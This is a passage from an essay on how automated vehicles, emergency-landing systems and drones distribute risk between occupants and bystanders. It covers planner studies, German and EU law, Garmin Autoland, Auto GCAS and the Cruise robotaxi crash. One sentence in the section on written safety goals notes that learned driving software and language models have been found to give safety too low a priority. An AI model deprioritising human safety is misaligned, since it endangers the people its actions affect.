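Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally, and a collision outside that area may be the road user's own responsibility. The second is mass. Motorised road users always carry a small responsibility because their mass endangers others. The third is room to act, as when a driver runs into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues want the system to be fair and to discourage pedestrians from stepping out on purpose, knowing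 the vehicle will stop. They concede that the software cannot judge every case well, since someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for their life.

### What the tests found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner weighted its principles equally, the "selfish" one minimised only the automated vehicle's risk, and the "standard" one did not account for risk. The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the vehicle did, so the test left out the responsibility term.

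Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The vehicle's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower with the ethical one. The ethical planner moved some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the vehicle, and their risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision does them more harm.

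The simulated crashes supported this less clearly. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to all road users outside the automated vehicle. There were few crashes, so chance may explain part of the difference between predicted risk and actual harm. The Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, announced that it would test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

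Li and Okhrin also worked in simulation, using the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train driving software on traffic that Waymo had recorded in six US cities. They report that their software reduced risk more than the comparison methods and still drove well. The risk terms treat all road users alike, but the training reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

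Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise the automated vehicle's risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the vehicle's risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for instance, the vehicle turned left in front of another car when the planner minimised only the vehicle's risk, but let the other car pass first when it minimised the average.

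Minimising only the risk to others did worst overall. It put the automated vehicle in considerable danger, and others were not consistently much safer than under the balanced version. Ignoring the vehicle's own risk therefore seems a poor policy even for a designer who cares mainly about bystanders.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. When the vehicle overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in, its planner may have calculated that there is enough room, but the other driver does not know that. Tolksdorf's planner therefore estimates how uncertain others are about the vehicle's next move. The researchers set that uncertainty by hand at three levels, and their simulated traffic did not react either, so the percentages describe calculated risk, not injuries. They also cite a published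 comment that some of Geisslinger's ethical principles can directly conflict, as happens with the worst-harm term in the shuttle example.

### Passengers first

In October 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager appeared to announce that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) reported an interview at the Paris motor show with Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for driver assistance and active safety. Von Hugo said that if only one death could certainly be prevented, the car should "save the one in the car". He argued that a car might sacrifice itself to spare people outside, but in a complex situation nobody knows what happens to them next, so the car should protect the people it is certain to save.

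This is a reason to take probabilities into account, which a risk calculation already does for everyone, but not to prefer the passenger when the car could save either person with the same certainty. Von Hugo also said that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations, but this attracted less attention. Fortune (2016) treated the preference for passengers as a company decision that would make the cars more attractive to buyers.

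In a statement that appeared in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the parent company, Daimler, then said that the press had misquoted the company and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. The company added that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow a decision for one person and against another. Despite this correction, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) wrote in *All things equal* that Mercedes-Benz had announced a preference for occupants.

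A decree of June 2022 filled in what the German Road Traffic Act leaves open about passengers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the provision the "Mercedes rule". Under this rule, when a vehicle can spare its occupants a life-threatening collision only by endangering the lives of others, it must not put its occupants' protection above that of the others. The European regulation that followed in August contains a similar ban and adds that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

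Both texts forbid a passengers-first ranking, but neither requires the opposite. The shuttle breaks the rule if it brakes in its lane because its passengers come first, but it may comply if it does so because it must not cross the centre line. An inspector would therefore have to examine how the controller ranks its options as well as what it does.

### Counting lives

Suppose a car that cannot stop is heading for five people and could turn towards one person instead. Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics does not clearly cover this choice, because being one of five people is not obviously a personal characteristic.

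The German Ethics Commission's ninth rule banned both distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting victims against one another. Parliament put only the first ban into the Act. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, still find it plausible that the Act follows the philosopher Immanuel Kant and rules out adding up lives. They base this on the Commission's view and the rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court. Lütge was a member of the Commission. Kirchmair reads the same text as leaving the matter open, which in practice lets manufacturers decide. All four agree that the public sector should settle the question.

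The case against counting lives rests on human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution declares inviolable. In a case about shooting down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people for others, because that would treat them as instruments. The one person in the example was in no danger until the car turned. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars conclude that no programme may offset lives against each other, and the lawyer Iris Eisenberger concludes the same for Austria. The Commission added that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, even if this is the only way to save them.

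The case for saving the larger number of people starts from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take precautions against deadly risks, including those of road traffic. Kirchmair argues that any rule would interfere with this right. If the state orders cars to protect the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one, but if it forbids them to, more people die whom the car could have saved. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths over time, and if the state sets no rule, companies make the decision.

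Kirchmair also argues that the airliner is a poor comparison. Shooting it down is almost certain to kill the passengers, whereas turning a car changes the probabilities of injury. The people on the road also share its dangers before anyone knows who will be in which group. If all six people in the example had an equal chance of being in any of the six positions, each would face a five-in-six chance of being hit if the car went straight on and a one-in-six chance if it turned. All six would therefore have reason to agree in advance that the car should turn.

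The Commission considered this argument and accepted that programming to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. That condition is hard to meet, because someone who usually cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who travels by bus, and so gains less from the rule or may even lose by it. The members could not agree on a single justification. In its report, the Commission rejects offsetting lives against one another, but accepts that minimising harm may be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger.

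European case law does not settle the dispute. The European Court of Human Rights accepted Russia's use of a potentially lethal gas to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair sees some support in this ruling for weighing probabilities, but concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, which is not true of a car turning towards a bystander. He concludes that Article 2 arguably neither forbids nor requires cars to protect the larger group, and that only a ruling by the court is likely to clarify the matter.

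The dispute also affects planners that minimise average risk. Choosing manoeuvre C over A halves the expected injuries, but an approaching driver who had nothing to do with the emergency bears a third of those that remain. A strict reading of dignity could forbid that choice. Kirchmair would probably describe it as a comparison of probabilities, since the driver's risk is only 1%.

Geisslinger's planner assigns a single risk value to each road user, so five pedestrians count five times but a bus with five passengers counts only once. A manufacturer would have to change the single value per road user if it wanted to protect the larger group, or the average-risk term if it wanted to avoid counting lives.

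The people who build and regulate these vehicles do not agree either. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts and presented each with two situations in which someone had to die, then varied the details to see what would change their answers. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives. Some of them gave practical reasons, for example that the car should give groups more room because their movements are harder to predict than one person's. In the second situation, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Eight experts held that, whatever the numbers, the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Three insisted on saving the occupant. The researchers recruited partly through personal recommendations, so these figures show a range of views but not how common each one is.

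### Choosing the crash that is someone else's fault

Ten of the experts put the rules of the road first. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues is one example of how a controller could do this. It splits the rule against collisions in two and gives avoiding collisions that would be the automated vehicle's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause.

One test compared two collision rules in the planning software of a test car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. Two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The software could brake by no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so a collision was unavoidable. With a single rule for all collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. With the fault-based ranking, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that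 was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. On those figures, the car would still have been travelling at about 15 km/h.

Good reasons support such a ranking. Traffic works because people who follow the rules can rely on others to do the same, and a vehicle that might cross the centre line whenever it calculated that doing so was better would weaken that trust. The driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and may be swerving too. One of Milford's experts warned that leaving the lane could take the car into a worse situation, and another would not program a car to kill people who had a right to be where they were.

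A fault-based ranking, which puts avoiding at-fault collisions above all else, also limits the manufacturer's liability, because fault often decides who pays. According to Taylor, Volvo and Audi had said by 2016 that they would take full responsibility for collisions their automated vehicles caused. A company that keeps such a promise saves money when its vehicle has a crash that someone else caused instead of one it caused itself, even if the crash is more severe. Censi and colleagues do not give this as their reason for the ranking, but the ranking would produce the same behaviour whatever the motive.

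Suppose the pedestrian in the shuttle emergency was at fault for stepping out. Swerving into the van or crossing the centre line could put the shuttle at fault, so the controller brakes in its lane. This choice has the highest total risk, and a passengers-first controller would make it too. If the ranking were applied strictly to all collisions, the controller would even hit a careless pedestrian at speed rather than scrape a parked van.

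Designers can avoid that result by ranking harm to people above fault, so that fault decides only between manoeuvres with equal harm to people. The sample hierarchy that Censi and colleagues drew up for an automated taxi puts human safety at the top. Geisslinger's responsibility term is another compromise, since it discounts a rule-breaker's risk but never ignores it. German law may limit even this discount. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify whether a vehicle may hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law, and they doubt that obeying a rule on one occasion is a personal characteristic like age.

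### Do such choices ever occur?

Many researchers object that this debate has too little to do with driving. Much of it borrows from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Milford and colleagues cite authors who argue that technology will prevent such situations or that they will be too rare to matter. Several of the experts they interviewed refused to choose between two deaths. One pointed out that steering and braking are continuous, so a car has far more than two options.

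Kirchmair adds that the famous cases had other purposes. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson took for granted which act was right and asked why people judge very similar cases differently. In 1915 the German lawyer Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could only choose whom to run over, and asked whether a court should punish the driver afterwards. None of them asked what a legislator should require in advance for millions of vehicles. The outcomes in these cases are also certain, whereas a real controller may be able to estimate how many people are in its path but not predict who will die.

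One reply is that rare events still happen when millions of vehicles drive billions of miles. A stronger one is that every planned path already distributes risk. Geisslinger and colleagues, following an expert group appointed by the European Commission, treat a dilemma as the extreme case of ordinary risk management. Long before a collision is unavoidable, a vehicle shifts danger from one person to another by how closely it follows a motorcycle or how much room it leaves when passing a cyclist. Milford and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent for a vehicle that could choose its position within the lane to reduce its own risk.

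Suppose a car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving 20 centimetres towards the cyclist lowers the passenger's risk of serious injury by one in ten million and raises the cyclist's by two in ten million. Nobody would call one such pass a dilemma, but if a fleet did this 100 million times a year, about ten fewer passengers and twenty more cyclists would suffer serious injuries. The German "Mercedes rule" would probably not prevent this, because it applies only when a vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

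## Automatic emergency landing in aircraft

A driverless bus that can't continue safely can usually stop at the side of the road, but an aeroplane has to land, and the nearest suitable runway may be half an hour away. If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, there may be nobody on board who knows how to land it.

Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, built its Emergency Autoland system to land an aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to a crash in October 1999. A Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive, then crashed in South Dakota. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600 SLS, a single-engine turboprop. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that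 by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried the system. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), from the same week, counted only one recorded use in a real emergency.

### What triggers it

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists three situations in which the system can also start by itself: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight and a long period without pilot input.

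In each of the three, other automatic functions act before Autoland. If the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly, software nudges the controls back. If the pilot keeps resisting the correction, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the wings, and Autoland takes over if nobody then responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate Emergency Descent Mode turns the aircraft and brings it down, by default to 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), where the air is thicker. Autoland starts once the aircraft reaches that height, unless the pilot has switched the descent mode off.

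The system then waits for up to 10 seconds after a button press, or 2 minutes after an automatic start, so that the pilot can cancel. The pilot can also take back control at any later time with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button. If a passenger presses the disconnect button by accident, the screen shows how to restart the system.

### How it chooses an airport

Autoland combines hard constraints with a weighted ranking. A candidate airport must have a published approach that an aircraft can fly by satellite navigation. It must also be within 200 nautical miles (370 km) or the distance the remaining fuel allows, whichever is shorter.

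The software then compares the runways' length, width and surface, the crosswind, the weather, the terrain and obstacles along the way, the fuel, and whether the airport has a control tower. It weights each criterion and ranks the airports in 0.8 seconds or less, according to Twin & Turbine, or 0.3 seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. Garmin's engineers began by asking how pilots make this decision, and had test pilots check the results.

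The software does not always choose the nearest runway. If the flight will take a while, it uses recent weather trends to estimate whether a thunderstorm could reach the airport before the aircraft does, and it changes the destination if conditions there become too bad. It is also unlikely to pick an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Avoiding these airports probably means a longer flight for the people on board in some places, but it keeps an aircraft that cannot follow instructions away from the busiest traffic.

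### How it flies, speaks and lands

Once active, Autoland sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a mayday call on the last frequency the pilot used. It then normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US aviation regulator, explains that this gives air traffic controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way. A second call gives the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes left until landing. The system repeats its messages every five minutes on the international emergency frequency, and every 90 seconds on the airport's frequency once the aircraft is within 12 nautical miles of the airport.

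Inside the aircraft, the screens replace the engine gauges with a map, the remaining fuel and the time to landing. A voice and short videos tell passengers what will happen next and how to talk to a controller. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, Franklin (2021) stresses that anyone sitting in front must keep their hands and feet clear of the controls because they move by themselves.

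AOPA's *Hands off* describes a demonstration flight in Kansas shortly before certification. The writer pretended to have chest pain and pressed the button at about 3,500 feet. The aircraft sped up towards an airport six minutes away, flew one circle to lose height and speed, and lowered its wheels and flaps. It approached with its nose turned into a 10-knot crosswind and straightened up a few hundred feet above the runway. Just before touchdown it raised its nose slightly to soften the landing, then braked to a halt. The system can then shut down the engine, and it warns other pilots that an aircraft is blocking the runway.

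### What it cannot handle

Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or respond to collision warnings to climb or descend. It avoids prohibited areas but may fly through restricted and danger areas and across national borders. The safety of other aircraft therefore depends on their pilots hearing Autoland's broadcasts and getting out of the way.

Autoland can't detect people or vehicles on the runway, and it may land against the direction of other traffic. A human pilot who saw a lorry on the runway would climb away and try again, but Autoland lands anyway. Recent software reads digital notices of closed airports, but older versions, which some aircraft still use, may choose a closed runway.

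Autoland also needs a working aircraft. It may fail after a mechanical fault, with empty tanks or with something jamming the controls. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. If no airport is in range, it keeps searching, and on the Cirrus Vision Jet the screens then show passengers how to release a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft. The head of Cirrus called Autoland the option for a "sick pilot, healthy airplane" and the parachute the option for the reverse.

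Regulators accepted a less reliable system than an airliner would need because an aircraft that has lost its pilot is already unlikely to land safely without it. Airliner autoland uses two or three copies of the main equipment, and the usual target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this standard would have put the system out of reach for small aircraft. He called the loss of the pilot a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chances of a good outcome are already low. A good outcome is still possible, as in 2024, when a passenger landed a King Air after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest (AIN, *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest*, 2026).

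Whether Autoland makes a landing safer depends on what would happen without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that it failed in one landing out of 100. If the pilot were unconscious and the passengers had a 10% chance of surviving on their own, Autoland would raise that chance to 99%. But using it in place of a healthy pilot who crashed once in 100,000 landings would make the landing a thousand times more dangerous. The flight manual for the King Air B200 accordingly limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

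### The flight of 20 December 2025

The one real emergency didn't fit that rule. A King Air B200 managed by Buffalo River Aviation left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. At 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. According to the company's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, the descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the crew decided to leave them on.

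The company's reasons were that the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions above mountains, that nobody knew why the pressure had failed, and that the system offers only full automatic control or none. The pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over. The company said they had acted "prioritizing life and a safe outcome over all other factors".

Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which was untrue. Another pilot in the area heard a crew member on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. But the airport's tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. The controller cleared it to land on any runway, closed the airport to other traffic and told at least one pilot to wait. The King Air flew a wide circle, landed safely and flew home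 the next day.

Autoland sent the false message because Garmin had expected frightened passengers, not two conscious pilots, and had given the system no way to announce that the crew was awake. In a recording from that day, one of the pilots explains that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The Air Current also found that the flight manual doesn't mention that Autoland cannot break off a landing, which a supervising pilot would need to know. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the crew would have had to notice it and take over in the last seconds.

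The FAA opened an investigation, and Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event. It is still debatable whether the pilots chose well. The manual allowed Autoland only for incapacitation, but US rules let a pilot deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The pilots were probably less reliable than usual because they were wearing masks in cloud and had an unexplained fault, which narrows the gap between the invented figures above. The landing succeeded, but one landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

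### A system that puts avoiding the crash third

Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US fighter jets, is designed for a conscious, capable pilot who often flies close to the ground on purpose. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to happen and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot within seconds.

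Its developers in the US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin published three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because the aircraft rarely needs saving, while the system is on during every hour of flight, so even a rare fault can do more harm than the system prevents. Suppose a fleet would lose five aircraft to collisions with the ground in a million hours of flight. If a system prevented four of these crashes but caused one every 200,000 hours by taking over when it shouldn't, it would add five, and the fleet would lose six aircraft instead of five.

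The second requirement protects lives less directly. If Auto GCAS kept pulling the aircraft up during low-flying practice, a fighter pilot would soon switch it off and lose its protection. It therefore intervenes only at almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft.

The first two requirements on the list work better as limits than as strict priorities. The designers first reduce the risk of harm and the number of unwanted interventions to an acceptable level, then prevent as many crashes as they can. A strict lexicographic order would make no sense, because a system that never acts does no harm and impedes nobody, so it would rank above every system that sometimes takes control. The limits are similar to the maximum acceptable risk in the car planner of Geisslinger and colleagues.

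Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the jet went into a dive. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up, and the student recovered. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Autoland, but Auto GCAS has a simpler job because it uses one standard escape manoeuvre and does not have to choose where to land.

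### How delay changed the options over the Hudson

Choosing where to land becomes much harder when the engines fail. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew considered returning to LaGuardia or gliding to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, but landed on the Hudson River instead. All 155 people on board survived.

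The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, later had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. In 15 usable attempts, they turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust. They landed safely in 7 of 13 attempts at LaGuardia and 1 of 2 at Teterboro, or 53% overall. The investigators considered these immediate turns unrealistic because a real crew needs time to understand what has happened and decide what to do. When they added a 35-second delay, the attempt to return to LaGuardia failed.

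At 200 knots, an aircraft covers 3.6 km during a 35-second delay. If it has no engine power and is flying away from the runway, it also has to glide that distance back, losing height it cannot regain. The delay can therefore put a reachable runway out of range.

Even with an instant decision, the airport would not have been the safer choice. If each of the seven failed attempts had killed everyone on board, turning back at once would have killed 72 people on average, plus anyone hit on the ground in one of the most densely populated parts of the country. Landing on the river was also risky, and the investigators attributed the survival of everyone on board partly to good visibility, calm water and the ferries nearby. A controller designed to put life first would have had to compare the chances of all three options within seconds, and only one delayed run shows how quickly the chance of reaching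 a runway fell.

### Planners that count people on the ground and in the air

In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) use Flight 1549 as an example of an emergency in which talking to controllers by radio takes too long. Their software plans the whole glide to a runway for an aircraft without engine power. Among the paths the aircraft can fly, the software looks for those that put fewer other people at risk. They tested it in simulation with a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aircraft, over Washington, D.C.

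To map the risk in the air, they divided the sky into 9,000 boxes and counted how much traffic passed through each on one afternoon and evening. They added helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aviation charts. Each of the three values runs from 0 to 1, and the risk at any point is

air risk = 0.5 × traffic + 0.25 × helicopter route + 0.25 × no-fly zone

The planner adds up this risk over time, so the total is in seconds. For example, a point inside a helicopter route with half the maximum traffic, and far from any no-fly zone, has a risk of 0.5, so spending 20 seconds there adds 10 seconds to the total. The planner calculates ground risk the same way, using the population density below the aircraft instead of traffic.

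The planner chooses a runway using a separate weighted sum. Reachability has a weight of 0.5, wind 0.1 and runway size 0.05, while avoiding a commercial airport and avoiding a military one have weights of 0.15 each. When two civilian airfields have the same wind and runways, but the commercial one is the easiest of all to reach, the planner still ranks the non-commercial one higher if its reachability score is more than 70% as high. Landing there leaves the people in the Cessna less margin for error but reduces disruption and danger to others. A controller designed to put passengers first would not make that trade.

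In 1,000 simulated emergencies, Tekaslan and Atkins compared their search with a simpler method that joins straight lines and circular arcs into a Dubins path. When they counted only risk in the air, both methods produced a path in 975 cases. The search was better in 621 of these, the simpler method was better in 95, and the two were about equal in 259. The search reduced average exposure from 8.1 to 3.9 seconds. In its best case, it found a gap between arriving and departing traffic and cut exposure from 79.8 seconds to 0.04.

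Including the risk to people on the ground made the results less clear. The search had the lower combined risk in 72% of 963 cases, but in one case it steered the Cessna around air traffic and over much more populated areas.

| Path | Risk in the air | Risk on the ground | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.32 seconds | 148 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Dubins path | 5.6 seconds | 27.6 seconds | 7.6 seconds |

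The last column follows from the paper's formula, which weights risk in the air at 0.9075 and risk on the ground at 0.0925. By this measure, the path from the search was nearly twice as risky as the simpler Dubins path. A fully automatic version would have flown the Dubins path, since Tekaslan and Atkins have it pick the less risky of the two.

The search went wrong because it adds up risk in the air along the entire path but looks at population density only one step at a time. The total for air risk becomes so much larger that, as the paper acknowledges, population density influences the path only where there is almost no risk in the air. The search therefore gives other aircraft something close to strict priority over people on the ground, although nobody decided that it should.

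The weights in the combined measure have a similar weakness, because Tekaslan and Atkins chose them to balance the area's average traffic and population values rather than estimating how many people a collision or crash would kill. The weights make one second in the busiest airspace count as much as about ten seconds over the most crowded neighbourhood. Neither the traffic value nor the population value is a probability of injury, so "lower risk" here means less exposure to places where people might be.

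The search took longer when it counted more people. The researchers set a limit of three seconds, roughly how long it takes to steady a Cessna 182 after its engine fails. When the search considered one destination and only risk in the air, it took 2.9 seconds on average on a laptop. Adding risk on the ground raised the average to 9 seconds, and trying several airports raised it to almost 30, with a maximum of over six minutes. Where the two methods differed noticeably, the search had a 62% chance of finding a better path within three seconds when it counted only risk in the air, and 36% when it also counted risk on the ground. The planner keeps the simpler Dubins path as a fallback because it is ready in under a second, which can make it more useful than a better path that comes too late. Airlines or pilots could also have the software calculate landing paths before take-off and store them.

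The tests used past traffic and a steady, known wind, and at least one runway was always within reach. The crew that landed on the Hudson could not be sure of reaching one.

### Drones that choose where to land

A small drone has no passengers and needs no runway, so protecting human life means keeping the drone away from the people below, even if that destroys it. The difficulty is recognising a safe place to land. Software that looks for flat surfaces may accept a pond, or an empty road that will have cars on it in ten seconds.

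In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in text, to help choose a drone's emergency landing site. Conventional software first estimates depth from the drone's downward-facing camera and picks out flat areas. The model receives cropped pictures of up to five of these areas and ranks them by flatness and visible hazards. The drone flies to the best one, takes a closer picture and asks the model again before descending. Ordinary control software flies the drone throughout, because the researchers considered it too risky to let a model that can invent things steer.

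Ortiz and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The smallest stood in for a model that could run on the drone, the middle one for a model at a nearby ground station, and the largest for one in a distant data centre, which the drone could lose contact with during the emergency. They conclude that such models can recognise hazards and complete a safe landing with an acceptable delay, without special training. The simulation assumed that the camera, laser scanner and motors still worked, which may not be true of a drone with a serious fault.

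The instructions require the model to choose one of the five pictures every time. Like a rule to choose the least bad outcome, this prevents the drone from hovering until its battery runs out. But the first step selects for flatness and size, so all five pictures could show places with people in them. The second look then has to catch the mistake, after the drone has used some of its time and battery to get there.

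## How written safety goals have failed in practice

The faults in the accidents below lay in how the software interpreted the scene, in a single bad sensor, and in safety rules that treated each vehicle as if it were the only one on the road. None of the accidents involved a controller weighing a life against property and choosing the property. Researchers have also found learned driving software and language models that give safety too low a priority, though mostly in tests.

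### A robotaxi that pulled over with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that the reports show the company in the best possible light, since Cruise wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

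The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both drove straight on towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman then started to cross against the signal.

| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 km/h | The woman steps onto the crossing. The software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
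| −5.3 | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, then stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 30 km/h | The robotaxi hits her and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
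| 1.83 | rising to 12 km/h | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

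Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. It did not act on this because it did not account for collisions between other road users. It then tracked her only for brief moments, and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. The automated car finally braked because its software detected an unidentified object in the road ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable person.

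Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 30 km/h within 6.6 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 5 metres per second squared if the brakes act at once, and somewhat more with a realistic delay. But the software sent the braking command half a second late, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

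The dragging had a different cause. Exponent's analysis, as reported by Carrier Management (2024), found that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led it to keep going instead of making an emergency stop. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull out of the traffic, as its routine for reaching a minimal risk condition required. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. It might have dragged her for up to 30 metres, but it stopped early because her body made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

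Ranking life strictly first would not have prevented the car from dragging the person beneath it. If the software has not registered that someone is under the car, it calculates no risk to that person from pulling over, but some risk to others from staying stopped in a traffic lane. A strict ranking would therefore favour pulling over even more strongly than a weighted sum would.

The controller needed to allow for the possibility that it was wrong. If it had assumed a 2% chance that somebody was under the car and would certainly be seriously injured if it moved, pulling over would have carried a 2% risk of serious injury, compared with perhaps 0.01% for waiting a minute in the lane with the hazard lights on. Either a strict priority order or a weighted sum with any reasonable weight on injury would then have kept the car where it was.

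In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman recommends that a vehicle stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. Waiting for remote confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could also have prevented the dragging, he writes. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

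Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles.

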